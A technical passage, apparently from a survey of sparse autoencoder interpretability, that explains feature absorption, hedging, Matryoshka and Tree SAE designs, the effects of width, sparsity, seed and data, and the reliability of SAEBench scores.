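Now change the encoder row of the parent latent to p − c and leave its decoder direction at p. Give the child latent the encoder row √2 c and the decoder direction (p + c)/√2:

| Activation | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | p |
| p + c | 1 − 1 = 0 | √2 | √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c |

The reconstruction is still exact, but at most one latent is active on any token, and L0 falls to 0.12. The average sum of the latent values, which the L1 penalty measures, falls from 0.14 to 0.10 + 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.128. The loss is therefore lower than for the clean SAE for any penalty weight. The parent is present on 12% of tokens, but its latent now fires on only 10% of tokens, so the latent's recall drops from 100% to 83% while its precision stays at 100%.

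Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. If the parent latent's encoder row is p − δc and the child's decoder direction contains a share δ of p, the penalty shrinks steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training can therefore reach full absorption gradually, even though L0 drops only at the end, when the parent latent stops firing.

The same arithmetic explains why wider SAEs absorb more. Suppose the parent has five children instead of one, each on a different 2% of tokens, and still occurs alone on 10%. The parent then occurs on 20% of tokens in total. If the SAE is wide enough to give every child its own absorbing latent, the parent latent fires only on the 10% where the parent occurs alone, so its recall is 50%.

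Trained SAEs behave as the calculation predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent latent's encoder gained a negative component along the child feature, and the child latent's decoder gained a component along the parent feature. The SAE had one latent for each feature, so a lack of latents was not the cause. In a similar test with twelve features, a BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although its loss has no L1 penalty. Because the number of active latents is fixed, when absorption keeps one latent inactive, another can activate to reconstruct something else.

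Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one variant, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. In another, the parent's strength varied, and the parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features had full strength and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. It still fires in some of these cases because the child latent adds p and c in a fixed proportion, and the parent latent corrects the amount of p. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A user who sets a threshold to remove weak, unclear firings will therefore also lose some genuine cases.

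### Hedging: one latent for two features

An SAE that is too narrow for absorption has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging. Suppose the two directions are the same as before, but the SAE has just one latent. The parent occurs alone on 8% of tokens and with the child on 2%. Ideally, the latent would represent p and ignore c.

Suppose that the latent uses the same direction d, of length 1, for its encoder and decoder. It reconstructs an activation x as (x·d)d, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (x·d)². The best direction is then the one for which the average of (x·d)² is largest. If u is the part of d along p and v the part along c, this average is

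0.08u² + 0.02(u + v)² = 0.10u² + 0.04uv + 0.02v²

Since u² + v² = 1, the maximum is at about u = 0.97 and v = 0.23, so the latent tilts towards the child. This makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent occurs alone and considerably better when both occur, and the average error falls from 0.020 to about 0.015. More pressure for sparsity doesn't prevent the tilt, because the latent fires on the same 10% of tokens whether or not it tilts.

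Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained such an SAE with the same 20% chance of finding the child alongside the parent. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of that with the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.23/0.97.

Hedging needs only a correlation between the features:

- If the features tend to occur together but each can occur alone, the latent takes on a positive part of the missing feature. A strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this, because such a latent also fires when only the missing feature is present.
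- If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent takes on a negative part of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.
- If the features are independent, the latent stays clean, but the decoder's offset absorbs the average of the missing feature.

A second latent solved the problem in the first two settings, but for a parent and its child it leads to absorption.

Hedging also does different damage from absorption. In the example with p and c, the tilted latent still fires on exactly the right tokens. If c could also occur alone, the latent would fire weakly there, which lowers precision unless the threshold is high enough. A latent that contains a negative component of the second feature can miss cases, because its value drops when both features are present. Steering with the tilted latent also adds some of the second feature to the model's activations.

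In real language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had to look for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, then continued training two copies of it, one with 64 new latents added. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two copies along the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting score was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones. It shrank as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width they tested. L0 had little effect on it.

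Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added a single latent to one SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest part of the new direction fired on "rel", an attribute of web links used mainly for such files, as one would expect from hedging. The remaining difference in wide SAEs is weaker evidence of hedging. Real activations don't fill all directions evenly, so latents might shift more along meaningful directions than along random ones even without hedging. The researchers suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but they did not measure how much of the gap it explains.

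### Telling the faults apart

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Several narrow latents replace a general one | A general latent is silent where a specific one fires | A latent contains part of another feature |
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error with too few latents |
| Relation between the features | General and specific | General and specific | Any correlation |
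| More width | Usually makes it worse | Makes it worse | Makes it better |
| Sign in the weights | Several encoder rows align with a probe for the concept | Parent's encoder contains −c, child's decoder contains +p | One latent's encoder and decoder tilt the same way |
| Remedy | Combine the latents | Make the general latents reconstruct on their own | Add latents |

The signs in the weights are suggestive but not conclusive. In the French court ruling example, the encoder row for legal text also differed from its decoder direction, but only because it had to cancel the overlap with French.

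Someone with labelled examples can check for absorption more directly. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version of their test that needs no intervention in the model. It takes the dot product of each active latent's contribution to the reconstruction with the probe direction, to see which latents supply the concept. This works at all layers and also finds cases where several latents do so together. But it requires a probe for the concept, which is itself a detector without the gaps that absorption causes.

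### What width and L0 can and cannot do

The simplest response is to train the SAE with different settings. A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. A higher L0 reduces absorption, but in the first-letter experiment it also lowered precision. A badly chosen L0 can also produce mixed latents. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their tests on Gemma Scope that changing width or sparsity is not enough to remove absorption.

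In theory, some concepts also can't be captured cleanly at any width. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of activations. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates all the cases from all the non-cases. Requiring several latents to fire together selects a region with more sides, but this region still contains every point between any two of its points. If some non-cases lie between cases, no finite number of latents can exclude them without also excluding cases. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem when separating a child from the rest of its parent. Their result concerns latents that must all fire. A user who requires only one of several latents to fire can cover more irregular concepts, but must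 first find all of those latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a single list of latents in which the beginning of the list also has to work as a smaller SAE. For a chosen series of sizes m, training minimises the sum

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. General latents tend to come first, because they reduce the error on many activations, and specific ones follow.

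The example with p and c shows why the nested loss discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest level contains only the parent latent, and the parent feature appears alone on 8% of tokens and with the child on 2%. If the parent latent doesn't fire when the child is present, that level reconstructs nothing on those tokens, and its average error is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. If the latent fires on both kinds of token with direction p, the error is 0.02. The tilted direction from the hedging example lowers the error further, to about 0.015, so the nested loss also encourages hedging.

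On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five levels, the smallest of which had 2,048. The gain on the first-letter task was large:

| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their slightly worse reconstruction made little difference to the model's predictions at higher L0, and their auto-interpretation scores were about the same. Bussmann and colleagues also removed the latents for one class of text and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. Matryoshka SAEs did better on this test than all six other designs. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, while those of the other designs often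 declined. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and still had a latent for female words that fired on both names.

On a model trained to play chess, however, where the board supplies known features, Matryoshka SAEs were about as good as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0.

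Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to limit the hedging by giving the smaller levels less weight. Hedging adds a positive part of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption adds a negative part, so with the right weight the two should cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner level gave almost perfect latents. When the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left some hedging with the most common child and some absorption with the rarest.

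They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random starts for each setting. Probing, splitting and targeted removal results were best when each level had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which gave the smallest level about a third of the weight of the whole SAE. Absorption was still low at this setting. Results on a related test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier, were better with more weight on the small levels, and they could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had also found that results on this test and on absorption got worse when they gave the small levels less weight. The best balance therefore depends on which test matters to the user.

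### Tree SAEs

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns specific latents to general parent latents, whereas a Matryoshka SAE orders its latents without recording which specific ones belong to which general ones. In a Tree SAE, a child latent can fire only when its parent fires. This rules out complete absorption between an assigned pair, because the child can't fire in place of its parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation on their own. During training, the method periodically moves specific latents that never fire to other parents.

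Cao and colleagues compared the designs at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK. With about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE. It also reconstructed the activations better than the other two, so it avoids the main drawback of nesting, at least on this small model. However, more of its latents never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

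Better reconstruction doesn't always come with cleaner latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. In tests by Cao and colleagues, this design had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than TopK.

Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, though the two were unrelated. They therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe for the specific concept. By this measure, Tree SAEs contained far more genuine pairs than the other designs, although some of their pairs still failed. The comparison somewhat favours the Tree SAE because its loss encourages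 the same alignment, so the results on splitting and absorption are better evidence.

The rule for firing requires only that the parent latent be above zero, so partial absorption is still possible. The rule also suits features that form a strict hierarchy, so if a feature sometimes occurs without its assigned parent, its latent must either miss those cases or rely on the parent latent firing where it shouldn't.

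## How width, sparsity, random seed and data change the dictionary

With any SAE design, the trainer must still choose how many latents to train, how many may fire at once, which random weights to start from, and how much data to use. Each of these choices changes which concepts the dictionary lists, although a concept dictionary should not depend much on them.

### Width

Early work on SAEs raised the possibility that a wide enough SAE would find all of a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

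Their test of completeness, SAE stitching, moves latents from one SAE into another. This works because the reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so one can add or remove a term and see how the error changes. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they looked up the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one and sorted the latents into two groups:

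- Novel latents have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller SAE. Adding one to the smaller SAE usually lowers its error.
- Reconstruction latents have a closer counterpart. Adding one usually raises the error, because the sum now contains the same information twice. It has to replace its counterparts instead, and this swap almost always lowers L0.

Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were novel, meaning that their similarity to every latent in the smallest SAE was below 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent fires, the smallest SAE's error is 0.59 higher than at other times, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So the smallest SAE leaves out some information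 entirely. The 0.7 threshold is a rule of thumb, and the researchers had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and shape, and it then needs two to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so L0 falls from 2 to 1. If the directions are at right angles and every feature has a strength of 1, the sum of the latent values also falls, from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with the nine combinations, even if colour and shape are independent. A user who looks for "blue" then finds separate latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, but none for blue in general.

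To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. They also gave a language model only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five, which it did correctly 73% of the time.

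The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so wide SAEs seem to repackage much of what narrow ones contain. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein, and the network could have a separate feature for him that merely overlaps with those for science and Germany. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units, and they advise trying several widths for each task. The best width for classifying text with single latents depended on the dataset.

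### Sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features active in the network, and that a lower value corrupts almost every latent. The usual comparison of reconstruction and L0 instead treats every reasonably low L0 as equally valid.

They first generated data from five features at right angles, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the correlated feature, positive where the correlation was positive and negative where it was negative. Most topics in ordinary text rarely occur together, so their features are negatively correlated,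 and a latent for French poetry could end up with a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of hedging, caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents overall. A small calculation based on the set-up of their proof shows why hedging lowers the error. Suppose the directions of two features are orthogonal unit vectors f and g. Each feature occurs alone on 10% of tokens, and they occur together on another 10%. The SAE has two latents, but only the stronger one may fire on each token.

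With the correct directions, the SAE perfectly reconstructs tokens that have one feature. On tokens with both, it misses one feature, which gives an error of 1 on those tokens and an average error of 0.10. If the first latent tilts to 0.85f + 0.53g and the second stays at g, the error on tokens with f alone rises to 0.28, but the error on tokens with both falls to 0.11, and the average drops to 0.038. The SAE has a lower average error when it mixes the features, even though it has enough latents to represent both separately.

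The same happened in data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the mixed one on a plot of error against L0. At an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixed, but many were correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

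Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training SAEs at several values of L0 and calculating for each one

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of decoder directions

If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions are more alike. The measure of this similarity, c, should therefore be lowest near the correct L0, and it was in the artificial data. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes on more than 100 tasks worked best around that L0. Many public SAEs have a lower L0, below 100.

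Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this evidence is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c hardly changed over a wide range of L0. In the first-letter experiment, single latents in Gemma Scope classified best at an L0 well below 200. No single L0 may suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents for Gemma 2 2B appeared to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The best L0 also depends on width. When the artificial data had 50 features but the SAE had only 25 latents, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11.

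### Random seed

Width and L0 can at least be matched to a purpose, but nobody has a reason to prefer one set of random starting weights to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of neurons in Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. The same latent can have a different position in each list, so they had to pair the latents up:

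1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every encoder row of one SAE and every encoder row of the other, and do the same for the decoder directions.
2. With the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, find the one-to-one pairing that has the highest average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

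Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell more slowly with each added SAE, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some unmatched latents have good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer words. Anyone who trains a single SAE will therefore probably miss some interpretable latents that another run would find.

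The overlap depends heavily on the set-up. It rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a higher L0. It was also higher between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in SAEs of equal width, partly because they used ReLU SAEs, mostly narrower ones, and compared only the decoder directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. They called latents stable if they had matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs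 (about 52% of latents) and unstable if they had matches in at most 5% (about 10%). More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

Raising L0 from 32 to 80 in these SAEs increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most SAEs have too low an L0, correcting it could make the dictionary less reproducible, at least for TopK designs. A trainer therefore can't find the correct L0 just by picking the value at which runs agree most.

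Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Finding a latent in several of these SAEs therefore doesn't show that it would also appear with a different seed.

### Training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of four designs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens. They compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, first by SAEBench scores and then latent by latent using Paulo and Belrose's matching method.

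Most of the scores did not depend on a large amount of training data. The language model predicted text almost as well from the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 25 million tokens as from those of the full-data SAE. Classification with a single latent worked about equally well at every amount of data. Scores for auto-interpretation, absorption and several tests of targeted removal rose and fell without a clear trend, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better than the full-data SAE.

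The latents themselves took much longer to settle. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner in both pairings | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Two latents can be partners in both pairings and still fire on different text. In one such pair, the latent from the small-data SAE fired on the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting. An SAE can thus score almost as well as the reference while sharing few of its latents, which is a problem for drawing conclusions from individual latents.

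Even these figures may be too high for independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, such as 2,782. With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, this would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also write that training used each activation only once and took the same number of steps for every data budget. These two claims are hard to reconcile with their fixed batch size, so the small-data SAEs may have had less training.

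The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The diverse samples contained unusually long activation vectors, 29% longer on average for Gemma at the smallest sample size. Training on the diverse samples led to better auto-interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Selecting data for readable latents may therefore give a less faithful picture of what the network usually represents.

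Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random subset learns the same latents as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that the loss has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and that training finds it. The differences between seeds suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

### Whether an unstable latent is a false one

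A latent that appears in one run but not another may be a product of noise, but it may also have a basis in the network. The network may have more features than one SAE can hold, so that each run finds some of them, or different runs may divide the same structure in different ways. Each explanation could be true of some latents, and they lead to different expectations.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often. This is roughly what we would expect if unstable latents were only noise. Labels of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more often, in 39% of cases compared with 11% for stable ones. But latents that fire on only 0.18% of tokens should have a small average effect, so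 the removal result doesn't show that they are useless when they do fire.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, although some still got high auto-interpretation scores. The stable latents of the trained model therefore depend on what it has learned, but a latent can have a readable label without reflecting anything a model has learned.

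The trained model's unstable latents, however, have a pattern that noise would not explain. Their decoder directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the subspace they occupy in one run fits the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as its own. Different runs therefore seem to learn different directions within the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where eighty features had directions of their own and another twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty in nearly every run but the twenty only about 25% of the time, although they did find the plane. Features that follow a curve instead of a straight direction could have a similar effect.

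This is good evidence that runs can find different directions within the same region, but it doesn't prove that every unstable latent has this cause. The region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so two runs could share it without having found the same features.

The best case for one larger set of true features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from the assumption that each representation is a sparse sum of fixed features, and prove that under certain conditions a small SAE will still find the most common ones. A feature is safe if

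pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which it is active, m is the width, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features after the m most common, and C is a constant. The conditions include a suitable L0 and, in the basic version of the proof, that any two features sometimes occur apart.

If this theory is right, the latents of a small SAE should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

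They also found a case in which splitting reversed. The best latent for the first letter "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too low an L0 causes some of the splitting that other researchers have attributed to width. These results are encouraging for the hope of a common dictionary, but they come from embedding models, which do a different job from models that generate text, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds in text-generating models.

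The theory also fits common features better than rare ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 1,600 latents in each SAE reappeared in at most 5% of runs. If these were all distinct true features drawn from one fixed set, that set would need at least 1,600 / 0.05 = 32,000 members, twice the width of the SAE. Superposition allows for that many features, but overlapping choices within a shared region would explain the same numbers without requiring so many.

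A latent that appears with every seed can still be flawed. When an SAE mixes two correlated features because its L0 is too low, the correlation comes from the data, so the same mixing can happen with any seed. Absorption can also recur, because it lowers the loss whatever the starting weights are. A second run helps find latents that the training data don't determine, but only labelled cases can show whether the others match their concepts.

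### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

The easiest remedy is a different design. In the tests by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2, designs with similar L0 differed as follows:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
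| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents. In this comparison, every gain in stability came with worse reconstruction. The ReLU design is the most stable, but it has the shrinkage that newer designs were meant to remove.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by combining runs. They collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. However, the method requires training several SAEs to get one. It also discards latents that only a few runs found, which may include the rare concepts a user is looking for. During the final training, some latents moved back towards less reproducible directions, so these directions seem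 to help with reconstruction.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) instead restricts where decoder directions can point. In an ordinary SAE they can point anywhere, and small changes in the training data can lead to a quite different dictionary. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights. The restriction works with existing designs such as TopK and JumpReLU, and it made SAEs more stable in tests on four vision models. Older dictionary methods were also more stable than ordinary SAEs, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

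Tying the directions to real activations can prevent an SAE from isolating a feature that never occurs without another. In the absorption example, with parent p and child c, the activations are zero, p or p + c. Any weighted average of these contains at least as much of p as of c, so an archetypal SAE in this strict form can't have a latent for c alone, leaving aside the decoder's offset. It could learn the same directions in every run and still be unable to separate "short" from "starts with S".

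## Checking a whole dictionary against known features and random baselines

Researchers can't test tens of thousands of latents one by one against labelled text, so they judge a whole dictionary by summary scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled the usual set of eight measures and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. A high score is evidence that a dictionary has learned concepts only if one that had learned none would score lower. Researchers have checked this with artificial data with known features, SAEs that keep some of their random starting weights, and SAEs trained on untrained language models.

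### The eight measures in SAEBench

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the model. Let H be the model's average error in predicting the next token, H₀ the error after setting the layer's activations to zero, and H* the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. Then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If H is 2.5, H₀ is 12.5 and H* is 3, the score is 0.95.

Three more measures are auto-interpretation, the absorption rate and k-sparse probing. The probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or the language of a document, and Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for a single latent. The remaining four measures change latents and check for side effects:

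- RAVEL copies some latent values from one name to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success on the first part and success on the second.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, then removes the latents for gender. Suppose this raises accuracy on balanced data from 0.60 to 0.70, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 0.95. The score is then 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.
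- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and compares the damage to the dentist classifier with the damage to the classifiers for other professions.
- The unlearning test suppresses latents for dangerous biology and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on that subject only.

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction do not reliably score better on the other measures. They looked most closely at SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered and Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven, but Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, single-latent probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and auto-interpretation, but made absorption and SCR worse for most designs.

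Reconstruction is still worth checking, because very poor reconstruction is a warning sign. Plain ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But reconstruction is a poor basis for ranking the better designs. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of unlimited width has one latent for every possible activation, so it reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explains nothing.

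### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, tested the measures themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random draws, then used the spread to calculate how much two single scores must differ before chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
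|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, both parts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Single-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Single-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs is almost as large as the score itself. Such thresholds cover only the noise in the scoring, and training a second SAE with the same settings adds more noise. Chanin considers the 113-dataset version of probing, a later addition to SAEBench, the most reliable measure he tested.

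Chanin also scored SAEs at many points during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. Karvonen and colleagues had based their conclusions on removing 20 latents and noted that the ranking of designs breaks down at 500. But SCR also fell with 10 latents removed for two of Chanin's four SAEs, and he advises against using either measure. The main finding about reconstruction still holds, because the Matryoshka design's good results on absorption and RAVEL don't depend on these measures.

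Small improvements are harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. A developer who trains each version once and picks the one with the highest score would often be choosing a version that scored well because of its seed.

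### Reconstruction and recovery on artificial data

None of this shows whether a dictionary contains the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. They then found the decoder direction most similar to each true feature.

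In one version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the frequencies had a long tail, from about one sample in 16 down to one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So two SAEs can explain the same share of the variance even when one has found five times as many features.

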